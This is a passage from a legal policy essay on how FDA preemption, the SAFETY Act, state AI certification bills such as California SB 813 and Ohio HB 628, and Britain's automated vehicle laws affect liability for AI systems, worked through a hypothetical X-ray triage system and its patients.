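The Congressional Research Service found that lower courts disagreed about which claims count as parallel, particularly claims about manufacturing defects. In *Buckman v. Plaintiffs' Legal Committee* (2001), the Supreme Court also barred state claims that a company won its clearance or approval by deceiving the FDA. If the provider hid its figures on small collapses from the FDA, the FDA can punish it, but A can't sue over the deception itself.

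### Which AI devices have which approval

By mid-2025, the FDA's public list of AI-enabled medical devices had more than 1,200 entries. About 97% had reached the market through clearance by equivalence, and only a handful had premarket approval. Most of the rest had used De Novo, a route for new kinds of device with low or moderate risk. The proportions for devices in general were similar in 2005, when the FDA cleared 3,148 and approved 32.

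So *Lohr* covers nearly all medical AI in the United States, including most software that sorts X-rays by urgency. Providers can argue that clearance has become more demanding since the pacemaker lead in *Lohr* was cleared. When a new device uses different technology from the older one, as a neural network often will, the manufacturer must supply data showing that it is safe and effective. This argument has some force, but the FDA is still comparing two devices, and the company chooses the older one. De Novo is a harder case because there is no older device, so the FDA must judge the new one's safety directly. The Supreme Court has not decided whether that review creates a federal requirement.

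Software also changes after release, and under the 1976 law a manufacturer needs the FDA's permission for any change to an approved device that affects its safety or effectiveness. Since December 2022, Congress has let the agency accept a predetermined change control plan along with the device. The provider describes the changes it intends to make, how it will test each one, and the risks. It can then make those changes without a new application, so the plan works as an envelope for the system's future versions. The AI Act has a similar exception for changes determined in advance, and the same commitment to retrain every three months and stay within the 2% could form the core of a plan submitted to the FDA.

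If the system has only clearance, the plan probably changes nothing for patients, because clearance does not bar their claims. If it has premarket approval, an update outside the plan breaks a federal rule and gives the patient a parallel claim. An update that follows the plan probably has the same protection as the original design.

The difficult case is a provider that could have made its system safer within its plan but did not. Under the reasoning in *Wyeth*, that freedom to act would defeat the provider's defence. But devices come under an express preemption clause, and a footnote in *Durnell* supports the opposite result. The majority reasoned that even if Monsanto could have added a cancer warning on its own, the EPA had not required one, so a state rule requiring it would still add to the federal requirements. On that view, a provider could be free to improve its system under the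 plan and still be protected by the approval if it didn't. If Congress doesn't want that result, it could write into the law that permission to improve a system does not protect a company that failed to use it.

The table applies these rules to the four patients' claims against the provider. "Goes ahead" means only that preemption does not stop the claim, and the patient must still prove it.

| Claim against the provider | System cleared by equivalence | System with premarket approval |
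|---|---|---|
| A: a safer design would have missed fewer than 2% | Goes ahead | Barred |
| B: the software should have refused children | Goes ahead | Barred if the FDA approved the design without an age check |
| C: the label should have limited the scanner's software as well as its model | Goes ahead | Probably barred |
| D: the update broke the limits in the change plan | Goes ahead | Goes ahead as a parallel claim |
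| D: the update kept to the plan but missed more small collapses | Goes ahead | Probably barred |

Outside medicine, there is usually no federal requirement that could bar a claim. No federal agency approves the design of the bank's letter-drafting agent. A certificate from a private assessor doesn't help, because an assessor can't impose a federal requirement, and the provider's own limits are not federal law.

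### The hospital and its doctors

Suppose the triage system is one of the few with premarket approval, and A sues the hospital instead of the provider. A complains that X-rays marked normal waited all weekend for a radiologist, and that managers ignored months of warnings about small collapses. The hospital's argument fails at the first step, because the FDA approved a device and imposed no requirement on weekend staffing or on how managers respond to complaints. The argument would also be weak at the third step, because a hospital can put more radiologists on duty without altering anything the FDA approved.

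Congress has also kept the FDA out of medical practice. A doctor may lawfully use a marketed device on a patient for a purpose the label doesn't cover, and state law determines whether that was careless. Riegel's doctor could not have used the approval to justify inflating the balloon to ten atmospheres. Staying within the limit of eight would not have given him Medtronic's protection either, since a patient could still argue that he should not have used a balloon in that artery at all.

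If A argued that the hospital must pay simply because the approved design was unsafe, the hospital could probably raise the same bar as the provider. The 1976 clause is not limited to manufacturers and covers any differing state requirement "with respect to a device". Few patients would bring such a claim against a hospital, because most states treat hospitals as supplying a service, not as selling the devices they use.

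Barring the claim against the provider can make things worse for the hospital, because a patient with one defendant left will pursue that one harder. States differ on whether the hospital may ask the jury to assign part of the blame to a provider that the patient can't sue. If the hospital pays and then seeks a share from the provider, its claim will probably be barred too, because it would rest on the same attack on the approved design. The deployer is better off where preemption fails. Levine settled with the clinic and the clinician who injected her, then sued Wyeth and won.

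A contract is the hospital's best protection. The trial judge in the Riegels' case held that preemption did not bar their claim that Medtronic had broken an express promise about the catheter, although the claim failed for other reasons. The provider chooses to give a written promise that the system will miss no more than 2%, so it is easier to argue that the promise is not a state requirement. When it buys the system, the hospital should ask for this promise and for an agreement to cover its losses.

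### Displacing state statutes and barring damages

Congress can preempt state AI statutes without preempting damages claims, although people often talk about "preemption" as if one brought the other with it. A state statute might require every provider to test for bias or register its system, and a company that sells nationally could face 50 versions. A damages claim comes after an injury and compensates the person who was hurt. In *Sprietsma v. Mercury Marine* (2002), a boat safety case, the Supreme Court called it "perfectly rational" for Congress to preempt state regulations but keep damages claims, as Justice Thomas recalled in *Williamson*.

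Scalia reasoned in *Riegel* that damages awards also control conduct, so a jury can disrupt a federal scheme as much as a state regulator can. This is true only for claims about matters the federal scheme decided, so it gives no reason to bar claims about staffing or about a risk that no federal official considered.

Federal pesticide law works in nearly the opposite way. A state may ban Roundup altogether, as the majority in *Durnell* accepted, but its juries may not award damages for the label's lack of a cancer warning.

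Whether federal approval bars a claim can depend on a single word in the statute. The vehicle law displaced state "standards" and expressly preserved common-law liability, while the device law displaced "requirements" and had no general clause preserving damages claims. Justice Stevens wrote in *Lohr* that Congress would have been more likely to choose a word such as "remedy" if it had meant to remove every claim. Twelve years later he voted with the majority in *Riegel*, conceding that the text covered ground Congress had not envisaged.

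Proposals to displace state AI laws carry the same risk. If Congress barred state "requirements" for AI systems without mentioning damages, providers could argue under *Riegel* that A's claim was barred too. A saving clause would help, but under *Geier* it may not be enough unless it also addresses conflict preemption. The device law is narrower, because it displaces state requirements only where a federal one applies to the device. A clause that barred state requirements for AI without replacing them with federal ones could bar A's claim even if no public authority had ever examined the triage system.

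## Statutes and bills that turn a certificate into a shield

Federal approval bars some claims because judges have read a general clause about state "requirements" to cover them. A legislature can also protect certificate holders explicitly, by enacting a defence and setting its conditions. Congress did this for anti-terrorism technology in 2002, and since 2025 lawmakers in several states have considered similar protection for AI.

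### The SAFETY Act and the government contractor defence

After the attacks of September 2001, makers of security equipment feared that one failure in a later attack could bankrupt them. The SAFETY Act of 2002 lets a company apply to the Department of Homeland Security for two levels of approval of a product or service. Designation caps the seller's liability after an act of terrorism at the amount of insurance the department requires, and rules out punitive damages. To grant certification, the department must also conclude that the technology will perform as intended, conforms to the seller's specifications and is safe for its intended use. A court must then presume that the seller has the government contractor defence.

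The Supreme Court set out that defence in *Boyle v. United Technologies Corp.* (1988). David Boyle, a Marine helicopter co-pilot, survived a crash into the sea off Virginia in 1983 but could not get out, and drowned. His father argued that the escape hatch was defective because it opened outwards, against the pressure of the water. The justices held, by five votes to four, that state law cannot make a military contractor pay for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment conformed to them, and the supplier warned the government of any dangers known to the supplier but not to the government. Justice Scalia included the duty to warn because a contractor would otherwise have a reason to keep quiet about those dangers. He added that the defence wouldn't cover a stock helicopter ordered by model number, since no official would have chosen the hatch.

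Those conditions would suit a defence based on an operating envelope fairly well. A public authority would have to approve precise limits, the system would have to stay within them, and the defendant would have to pass on what it knew. The hospital with the triage system would fail the last condition if its managers had not passed on the radiologists' complaints about small collapses.

The SAFETY Act spares a certified seller most of this. The presumption applies even if the seller never sold anything to the government. A claimant can overcome the presumption only by showing that the seller committed fraud or wilful misconduct when giving the department information during the review. Read literally, the act lets a seller keep the defence even if it discovers a dangerous fault a year after the review and hides it.

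The department's regulations extend the protection to deployers by allowing victims to sue only the seller, not the businesses that bought or used the technology. MGM Resorts relied on this after a gunman fired from its Mandalay Bay hotel in Las Vegas into a music festival crowd in October 2017. MGM had hired a security contractor with SAFETY Act certification, and in 2018 it sued more than 1,000 victims for a declaration that it was not liable to them. It later settled with the victims for up to $800 million, so no court ruled on the argument. MGM would also have needed the shooting to count as an act of terrorism, a decision the act leaves to the Secretary of Homeland Security.

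That restriction makes such a strong shield easier to accept. The act covers rare events in which somebody else is mainly to blame, whereas a triage system with a 2% miss rate harms patients every year in ordinary use. Certification lapses if the seller changes the technology in a way that could significantly reduce its safety or effectiveness. If a provider updated its model every month, the parties would often have to argue about whether the certification was still in force.

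### Ball's plan and Fathom's campaign

The American nonprofit Fathom has led the effort to offer AI companies a similar bargain. Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025) credits Dean Ball, a policy fellow at Fathom and former White House adviser, with helping to devise it. Ball's *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes that governments authorise several private bodies to oversee the developers of the most advanced AI systems. If a developer chose to join, the body would check that it met a heightened standard of care, and in return the developer would be protected from tort claims over its customers' misuse of its systems.

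Ball wants these bodies to compete on cost, technical standards and methods of checking, with safeguards against a race to the bottom. He also wants them to oversee companies, not individual models, because developers now update models almost weekly. This keeps certificates from going out of date, but it leaves no operating envelope. If a certificate approves a company's general practices, nobody can check whether a particular X-ray was inside its limits.

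A deployer gains nothing from Ball's plan and may lose by it. The hospital is the provider's customer, so if it ran the triage system on a 15-year-old, that could be the kind of misuse for which the provider would be protected from liability. Ball's plan doesn't cover this case, since it concerns frontier developers and excludes physical products such as self-driving cars and robots. But if a legislature copied the idea for ordinary AI products, B would have only the hospital left to sue.

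In *Independent Oversight Marketplace for AI*, Fathom argues that legislators don't have to choose between one federal law and a patchwork of state laws. Fathom's co-founder Andrew Freedman told Axios in October 2025 that he expected bills in several states.

### How California's shield became evidence

California's SB 813, written by Senator Jerry McNerney and sponsored by Fathom, was the first of these bills. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), the original version gave defendants a complete defence to claims for personal injury and property damage if a private certifier designated by the state attorney general had certified the AI when the harm occurred. The only exception was intentional misconduct.

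The defence also covered deployers. In the committee's hypothetical, a company buys certified software for its self-driving cars, notices serious safety problems and puts the cars on the road anyway. When a car kills a pedestrian, the family cannot recover damages from either the company or the developer. The committee also noted that the attorney general could not modify a certifier's plan, that certifiers would audit their own independence, and that Fathom hoped to become a certifier.

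On 29 April 2025, McNerney agreed to replace the defence with a rebuttable presumption of due care for developers only, so deployers lost their protection entirely. Any admissible evidence that the court found contrary to the presumption would have rebutted it. The presumption would have given developers very little, since a negligence claimant needs such evidence anyway.

By January 2026 the presumption had gone too. The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) describes a new state commission that would designate independent verification organisations, the bill's new name for the certifiers. TechNet, a technology trade association, opposed the bill and complained that it now lacked "clear incentives". In July, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) proposed the clause that finally settled what effect an audit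 would have in court.

The governor signed the bill on 9 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the final text, which no longer creates a commission. Instead, a state agency has until January 2028 to set criteria for the verification organisations. No company has to use one, and failing to meet one of the new standards does not by itself make anyone liable. If someone sues over harm from AI, the fact that an audit took place under such a standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action". The bill originally offered a complete defence, but 18 months later it was close to the ordinary rule in the *Restatement*. An older summary by the law firm Pillsbury describes a "certification shield" that the enacted law doesn't contain.

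The clause refers to the fact that somebody performed an audit, not to a good result. If auditors found that the triage system missed one in ten small collapses, patient A could use the audit against the hospital if it had read the audit and done nothing. The clause also covers claims over a defendant's "use" of AI, so it applies to deployers as well as developers.

### Ohio's presumption against liability

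The strongest shield still under discussion is the Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 628*, which Representative Ty Mathews introduced in December 2025. Under the bill, the attorney general would license verification organisations for specific risks. Verification would be voluntary. In a claim for personal injury or property damage, a court would presume that the defendant was not liable if a licensed organisation had verified the AI at the time of the injury, the injury arose from a risk the organisation had verified, and the AI belonged to any market segment the licence specified.

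The word "rebuttable" makes this sound milder than it is. To overcome the presumption, the claimant must show two things by clear and convincing evidence, a much higher standard than the usual "more likely than not". The defendant must have done something on the bill's list, and that conduct must have been a proximate cause of the injury, meaning a sufficiently direct one. The list covers:

- intentional, wilful or reckless misconduct
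- obtaining verification through material misrepresentations or omissions
- breaking promises made to the verifier, or a condition on which verification was expressly based
- not telling the verifier about new risks, known weaknesses or material changes
- not carrying out corrective action that the verifier had ordered

Ordinary carelessness is not on the list, so a deployer that supervised a verified system badly, but not recklessly, would usually win. Here the bill is much closer to California's original defence than to the presumption that replaced it. The Ohio Legislative Service Commission, which advises the state's lawmakers, confirms in its note on the bill's costs that the Ohio presumption would cover deployers as well as developers. It expects the presumption to affect very few cases in the near term.

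Some of the rules on verifiers look hard to apply. The attorney general must revoke a verifier's licence if a system it verified causes a material harm of the type the verifier seeks to prevent, unless the public interest justifies a chance to put things right. If the verifier had accepted a 2% miss rate, the first miss that seriously hurt a patient could trigger revocation, although everyone had expected such misses. The bill treats that event as the verifier's failure but makes nobody liable for it. A verifier may also change its methods as soon as it notifies the attorney general, who then has six months to object. If the new methods were too lax, systems that passed them could benefit from the presumption in the meantime.

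The record for Ohio *House Bill 628* lists three committee hearings in March 2026 and no vote. Fathom and the Ohio Chamber of Commerce testified in favour. The bill lapses if the legislature doesn't pass it before the two-year session ends this month.

### Other verification laws and bills

Most other states that have taken up the idea have started with studies or trials. Virginia's law, which Fathom (2026) welcomed when the governor signed it in April, directs a legislative commission to consider a verification scheme. The Virginia General Assembly's *Chapter 426* required the commission to report by 1 November. Connecticut has a pilot programme for up to five verifiers, according to a bill analysis by the Connecticut General Assembly (2026). BABL AI, a company that audits AI systems, gives the pilot's start date as July 2027.

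*Sweeping AI, Online Safety Bill Impacts All Industries*, from the Connecticut Business & Industry Association (CBIA), objects that the pilot provides no true legal safe harbour. An earlier version of the bill included a safe harbour programme for AI users instead of developers. According to a separate analysis by the Connecticut General Assembly (2026), it offered them certain protections under the state's data privacy and unfair trade practices laws. Patients' injury claims are not usually based on either law, so the programme would have done little to protect the hospital against A.

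In Congress, the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft from June 2026, would require the largest developers to hire a licensed verifier twice a year. According to Fathom, the FRONTIER Act would license competing verifiers and hold them to one public standard, the adequate mitigation of catastrophic risk. Both concern the most capable models, so they would be of little use to a hospital deploying an X-ray classifier.

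### Rewards for following a recognised framework

Some states reward companies for managing risk according to a recognised framework, without requiring a certificate. The best-known framework is the AI Risk Management Framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency. It describes how an organisation should identify, measure and reduce the risks of its AI systems, but it does not set acceptable error rates.

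The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, prohibits certain intentional abuses, such as deploying AI to discriminate unlawfully. A company avoids a penalty if it discovers its own violation in one of several ways, including an internal review, and substantially complies with NIST's framework for generative AI or a similar one. Only the attorney general can enforce the act, so this defence protects the hospital from the state but has no effect on a negligence claim by A.

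Colorado's AI Act of 2024 had a similar defence. A developer or deployer that found and cured a violation could avoid liability if it also followed NIST's framework, the international standard ISO/IEC 42001 or an equivalent. Again, only the attorney general could sue. The act never took effect in that form. According to Mondaq's *Connecticut Enacts Comprehensive AI Legislation*, Colorado amended it on 15 May 2026, about six weeks before its postponed start date. The defence may not have survived the amendment, even for a company that had adopted a framework in order to qualify. If it did survive, it would not defeat a patient's claim for injury.

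Ohio has gone further in cybersecurity. Since 2018, a business there has had a complete defence to tort claims that its poor security led to a data breach, if it can prove that its written security programme reasonably conformed to a recognised framework. Connecticut's 2021 version only removes punitive damages. The Ohio law might protect the bank if its letter-drafting agent leaked customer files. It is closer to a true deployer's defence than most of the AI bills, because the deployer must prove something about its own conduct and can't simply produce its supplier's certificate.

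### The designs compared

| Design | What the approval covers | Who approves | Who gets protection | Claims affected | Effect | How the defendant loses it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFETY Act certification, 2002 | Anti-terrorism product or service | Department of Homeland Security | Seller, and under the regulations buyers and users | Losses from an act of terrorism | Presumed government contractor defence | Fraud or wilful misconduct in the application |
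| Ball's plan, 2025 | Frontier developer's practices | Private body with government authorisation | Developer | Tort claims over customers' misuse | Protection from liability | Loss of the private body's approval |
| SB 813, March 2025 | AI model or application | Private body that the attorney general designates | Any defendant | Injury and property damage | Complete defence | Intentional misconduct |
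| SB 813, April 2025 | AI model or application | Private body that the attorney general designates | Developer | Injury and property damage | Presumption of due care | Contrary evidence |
| SB 813 as enacted, 2026 | Controls on an AI system or model | Auditor using a recognised standard | No particular party | Any claim that AI caused harm | Evidence only | Does not arise |
| Ohio HB 628 | AI model or application, for named risks | Private body with a state licence | Any defendant | Injury and property damage from a verified risk | Presumption against liability | Listed misconduct that caused the injury |
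| Texas AI act, 2026 | Company's own risk management | Nobody | Developer or deployer | Attorney general's penalties | Complete defence | Not discovering the violation itself |
| Colorado AI Act as passed in 2024 | Company's own risk management | Nobody | Developer or deployer | Attorney general's enforcement | Complete defence | Not finding and curing the violation |
| Ohio data-breach law, 2018 | Company's own security programme | Nobody | Business that suffered the breach | Tort claims over poor security | Complete defence | Programme falls short of the framework |

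The two complete defences in force for AI or data, in Texas and Ohio, depend on the defendant's own conduct, so neither protects a deployer merely because its supplier holds a certificate.

### What the federal bills would do to liability

Since the summer, the argument in Washington has moved away from liability shields. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, reports that the White House wants lawsuits, not new rules, to keep AI safe, though experts doubt that existing US law covers AI agents that go wrong. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, expects conflicts over who pays. A certificate that blocks lawsuits would fit poorly with a policy that relies on them to enforce safety.

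Senate negotiators have discussed a bill that would put a duty of care on the developers of the most advanced models. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a duty to design products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks, a government power to block releases, and an override of state AI laws. No text was public in September, so it was unclear whether an injured person could sue for breach of the duty, or whether the override would bar ordinary damages claims, as the medical device clause did in *Riegel*. A developer might also argue that a decision not to block its model was a federal finding that the model was safe. After *Durnell*, that argument would need a statute that required officials to make such a finding before release.

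Anthropic's draft bill, which Politico published in October, raises the same problem. It would override some state laws. The Next Web reported that Anthropic had called the wording "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

Other proposals would widen liability instead. The CLAIM Act, a draft from Representative Lori Trahan, would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Trahan is also a co-author of the Great American AI Act, so she evidently thinks the law can require outside verification and widen liability at the same time. Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have introduced a bill that would make both the operators and the developers of AI agents liable for hacking incidents (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*). A bank that runs an agent could be an operator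 under that bill and so might face a new claim, whereas the CLAIM Act targets the company that built the agent.

### The case for a shield

Supporters mainly argue that a certificate makes liability predictable. A hospital can't know in advance what a jury will think reasonable for a new technology, and juries may disagree. A public standard that experts keep up to date would tell it what to do. The Consumer Attorneys of California replied in 2025 that courts already consider whether a defendant met industry standards, so a good standard would help careful defendants without any statute. That is true, but a hospital that complies still has to pay for a trial, and it may lose. A shield moves this uncertainty from the hospital to patients, who then can't know whether anyone will compensate them.

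Their other argument is that companies need a reason to accept scrutiny. Verification is voluntary under the California law, the Ohio bill and Ball's plan, and a developer that opens its records to an outsider takes a risk. Freedman maintains that a certified system still carries risk, but less than the industry standard. If the shield brings in companies that would otherwise have no outside check, the public might be safer overall.

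The Judiciary Committee suggested that certificates could have commercial value without legal protection, because customers and government buyers may prefer certified systems. Freedman himself expects certifying bodies to emerge whatever legislatures do, which weakens the case for offering companies immunity. TechNet's complaint about missing incentives supports the case for immunity. California's scheme offers neither a presumption nor a defence, so it will provide some evidence of whether developers seek verification without them. If few have hired a verifier by 2030, supporters of a shield will have a much stronger argument.

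### The case against

Critics worry first about the certifiers. Clients choose and pay them, so a strict certifier may lose business to a lenient one. The profession is also immature. The California Chamber of Commerce and other business groups opposed the state's register of AI auditors in a letter that called the current auditing ecosystem "virtually non-existent". The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed assessment system could protect AI companies more than people. It cites a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools but seems to have been too narrow to change employers' practices much.

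Supporters can answer that legislators have written rules against this problem. Under the California law, verifiers may charge market rates but may not let their fee depend on the result. Ohio's bill requires verifiers to be independent of the AI industry and lets the attorney general refuse or revoke a licence. These rules should prevent the crudest abuses, but they do less about a verifier that is honest but not very good. As the French litigation over breast implants showed, it can take a long time to establish that a certifier missed something. A jury can discount a poor certificate if it is only evidence, but if the certificate is a shield, the patient bears the loss from the verifier's mistake.

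A second objection is that immunity removes the reason to be careful after certification. The Judiciary Committee thought deployers would have a reason not to examine a certified system's dangers, because what they learned could make the harm look intentional. Ohio's drafters partly address this, since a defendant that doesn't report a known weakness to the verifier can lose the presumption. But a deployer that never counts its system's misses has no known weakness to report. Studies of medical devices give some evidence of how much liability affects safety in practice.

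The remaining objection is that the shield leaves injured people without compensation. Supporters can reply that most injured patients receive none now, so preventing injuries may be worth more to them than a right to sue. Patients as a group are no worse off only if certification reduces the harm by at least the share for which they would otherwise have been compensated. Suppose an uncertified system misses 12 collapsed lungs a year at a loss of $50,000 each, and a third of the patients are fully compensated. Patients then bear $400,000 of the $600,000 loss. If certification cuts the misses to eight but the shield blocks every claim, they still bear $400,000.

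Even then, the eight injured patients have lost their claims, and the four who escaped injury will never know they did. A legislature could avoid this trade-off by keeping compensation and changing only who pays it.

### Which designs would cover the hospital

California's original bill would have given the hospital the most protection. It required only that the system was certified when the patient was hurt, not that the hospital had used it within its limits. Read literally, the bill would have defeated A's claim despite months of complaints, and B's claim even though the certificate did not cover children. Since certifiers had to specify the scope of each certificate, B could have argued that one limited to adults was no certificate for a 15-year-old. But the bill did not make use within that scope a condition of the defence.

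Ohio's bill deals with conformity only indirectly, and mostly to the patient's disadvantage. Once the hospital shows that the system was verified for the risk of missing a collapsed lung, B must prove that the hospital broke an express condition of the verification. B could easily prove this from the date of birth on the image if the adults-only limit was such a condition. But B must also prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that the breach caused the injury. If the system might well have missed the same collapse in an adult, B would probably lose.

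A would have to rely on the complaints. If the hospital never passed them to the verifier, A could argue that the hospital concealed a known weakness. The hospital might answer that the provider had arranged the verification and that nobody had required the hospital to report anything. The bill's wording allows either reading. A would then have to prove that the verifier, if told, would have acted before A's X-ray, which is hard to prove to so high a standard. It might be easier to sue over the weekend delay and argue that the staffing, not the AI, caused the injury, so the presumption doesn't apply.

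C's case might depend entirely on whether new scanner software was a "material change" that the hospital should have reported. D's position is odder, because if the provider updated the system without telling the verifier, D could rebut the presumption against the provider but not against the hospital. Only the conduct of the defendant relying on the presumption matters under the bill. D could get round this only by persuading the court that the updated version was no longer the one the verifier had approved.

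The SAFETY Act would not help the hospital, since a triage system isn't anti-terrorism technology. The Texas act would help it only against claims brought by the attorney general. Under the law California actually passed, the hospital could present its audit to a jury, but A's lawyers could also present the complaints.

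## Regimes in which certified use moves the liability to someone else

Under federal preemption or Ohio's bill, the injured person loses whatever compensation the company avoids paying. Some other schemes protect the user of a dangerous machine but make someone else compensate the people it injures. Britain has designed such a scheme for self-driving vehicles, based on something very like a certified operating envelope.

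### What Britain authorises

The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* lets the transport secretary authorise a vehicle that can travel safely and legally without anyone controlling it or watching the road in case they need to step in. The test depends on place and circumstances, so a car could pass for motorways but not for town centres. The authorisation must specify where and when each self-driving feature may operate, how it switches on and off, and whether a person must be ready to take over.

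The Act sets no failure rate like Levy and Perl's δ, but requires ministers to publish safety principles framed so that authorised vehicles will be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. Confirming that vehicles meet this standard for fatal crashes would take hundreds of millions of miles of driving.

Every authorised vehicle must also have an "authorised self-driving entity", a company responsible for how the vehicle drives, probably its manufacturer or software developer. The company must be of good repute and financially sound, and it is listed on a public register. Ministers can suspend or withdraw the authorisation without the company's consent, and a single traffic infraction by the vehicle is enough grounds to do so.

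### The person in the driving seat

Someone who switches on a feature that needs a human in reserve becomes the "user-in-charge". Under sections 47 and 48 of the Act, this person generally commits no offence for how the vehicle then drives. If it runs a red light, the regulator deals with the company. The Department for Transport's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 Explanatory Notes* (2024) list what the user must still do, such as staying awake, remaining fit to drive and making sure children wear seat belts.

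A user who relies on the immunity in court must prove that they were the user-in-charge at the time, so the vehicle's logs matter here too.

The immunity covers only individuals and only offences, so it gives a deployer less than it may seem to. A company that runs driverless vehicles will need an operator's licence, which makes it generally responsible for detecting problems during a journey and responding to them. The hospital with the triage system resembles that company, and its radiologist resembles the user-in-charge.

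### The insurer pays first

Compensation comes under an earlier law, the *Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018*. If a car driving itself on an approved motorway runs into the back of a motorcycle, the rider can claim from the car's insurer by showing that the car caused the accident while driving itself. The rider doesn't have to prove that anyone was careless or that the software was defective, and the insurer can't defend the claim by showing that the car was within its approved conditions.

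The insurer can then recover what it paid from anyone who was liable to the rider, such as the manufacturer under product liability law. The insurer, rather than the rider, therefore has to argue that the car was defective. If the car was not defective and nobody was careless, the insurer can't recover anything, and the loss is spread across its customers' premiums instead of falling on the rider.

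The insurer must also compensate the person in the driving seat, who under an ordinary policy usually gets nothing for injuries in a crash they caused. But it owes that person nothing if the accident was wholly due to their negligence in letting the car start driving itself when it shouldn't have. The policy can also exclude their injuries if they made prohibited software changes or failed to install an update they should have known was critical to safety. Even then, the insurer must pay the rider in full, and can then recover the money from the insured person at fault, as far as the policy allows.

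The Act doesn't define "caused", so if a child runs into the road and the car brakes as hard as any car could, a court will have to decide whether the car even partly caused the accident. If it did, the insurer can still ask for a reduction in damages because of the child's own conduct, though English courts are reluctant to blame young children.

### Handovers, and cars outside their approved conditions

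When a car needs its user to drive, for example because it is about to leave the motorway, it issues a "transition demand", and the user has a set period to take control. The Act does not specify how long. The Department for Transport's *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework* (2025) cites an international rule for lane-keeping systems that requires at least ten seconds. The car must keep driving safely and legally during the period, signal again when it ends, and cope safely if the user does nothing.

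The immunity ends when the period does, so a user who slept through the warning can be prosecuted for what happens next. But the user is protected if the offence resulted from the car's failure to cope safely as its authorisation required. Once the user produces some evidence of that failure, the prosecution must disprove it beyond reasonable doubt. The Act also protects a user who takes control one second before a collision that the car has made unavoidable, if they then drive as well as one could reasonably expect of a careful and competent driver.

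The immunity depends mainly on whether the feature was switched on, not on whether the car was inside its approved conditions. A user outside the approved locations and circumstances loses it only if they deliberately tampered with the car to make the feature work there, or knew that somebody else had. The insurer's liability works the same way, because a schedule to the 2024 Act treats a car as driving itself whenever an authorised feature is switched on.

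| What happened | User's immunity from driving offences | Does the insurer have to pay an injured stranger under the 2018 Act? |
|---|---|---|
| The car crashed inside its approved conditions | Kept | Yes |
| The car wrongly let the user switch the feature on elsewhere | Kept | Yes |
| The user tampered with the car so that the feature worked elsewhere | Lost | Yes, but it may be able to recover the money from the user |
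| The user ignored a transition demand and the period ended | Lost, unless the car then failed to cope safely | Yes, if the feature was still engaged |
| Ministers had withdrawn the authorisation, and the user couldn't have known | Kept | Doubtful |

A conformity defence would make the user prove that the car was inside its envelope. The British scheme instead makes the company responsible for keeping it there, which is roughly what the plaintiffs in *Benavides* said Tesla should have done. This seems right for a car, since software can check which road the car is on more reliably than a passenger can.

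The last row shows what looks like a gap in the drafting. The 2024 Act preserves the immunity of a user who couldn't have known that ministers had withdrawn the authorisation, but it has no matching rule for the insurer, whose liability under the 2018 Act covers only authorised vehicles. The injured rider might have to prove that somebody was careless, although the person in the driving seat had no duty to watch the road.

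### A scheme that has not yet started

Nobody has used this scheme yet. The insurer's liability has been law since April 2021, but it applied only to vehicles on an official list, and the law firm Simmons & Simmons notes in *Liability to Licensing* that the government had never published one. The 2024 Act replaces the list with authorisation, but ministers can't authorise any vehicle until Parliament has approved the safety principles. The principles were still a draft in September 2026, according to the *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026) by ITS UK, a transport technology association. The Department for Transport has said that the full Act will take effect from the second half of 2027.

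Part of the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 is already in force. Permits for automated passenger services started on 15 May 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 (Commencement No. 2) Regulations 2026* (2026). London's first robotaxi service, which uses cars from the British company Wayve on Uber, did not use these permits. Its cars are licensed as private hire vehicles, so the law requires a human driver (Popa, 2026, *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat*). In October, the London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) reported that fully driverless passenger services had yet to launch anywhere in Europe. The committee was also unconvinced that safety results from American cities would hold on London's roads.

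The rules on data are also unfinished. The Law Commissions, the official bodies that reviewed this area of law, wanted each car to record the time and place whenever the feature switches on or off, or the car issues a transition demand or detects a collision. They wanted companies to keep the records for 39 months, to cover the three years allowed for an injury claim plus three months to retrieve the data. The government is considering this. The AI Act requires deployers to keep logs for at least six months.

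The Law Commissions also recommended a duty to disclose data to insurers. The 2024 Act does not impose one, though ministers can add it to the conditions of authorisation. If they don't, insurers may have to rely on consent terms in their customers' policies, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells in *Insurance at the front line of automated vehicle regulation*. An insurer with thousands of claims is still much better able to press a manufacturer for records than one injured person.

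### Germany's keeper

In Germany, a vehicle's keeper, the person or company that runs it on their own account, remains liable under section 7 of the Road Traffic Act for deaths and injuries caused by its operation. The keeper can avoid liability only by proving force majeure, an extraordinary outside event that no reasonable care could have prevented. A collision caused by a self-driving function that works exactly as approved doesn't qualify.

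The driver is in a better position. Section 18 also makes the driver liable, unless they prove they were not at fault. Someone who used an approved function as intended can often prove that. However, a German driver has to do more than a British user-in-charge. They must take over when the car prompts them to, and also when obvious circumstances show that the conditions for using the function no longer hold.

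If Germany applied the same rule to medical AI, the hospital would be the keeper, and its certificate would not defeat A's claim. In return, German road traffic law caps a keeper's no-fault liability at €5 million per accident for deaths and injuries, or €10 million if an automated driving function caused the accident. Insurance is compulsory, and victims can sue the insurer directly. An automated car must also record when control passes between driver and system, and the data must be kept for three years if there is an accident.

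### Airlines and a partial defence

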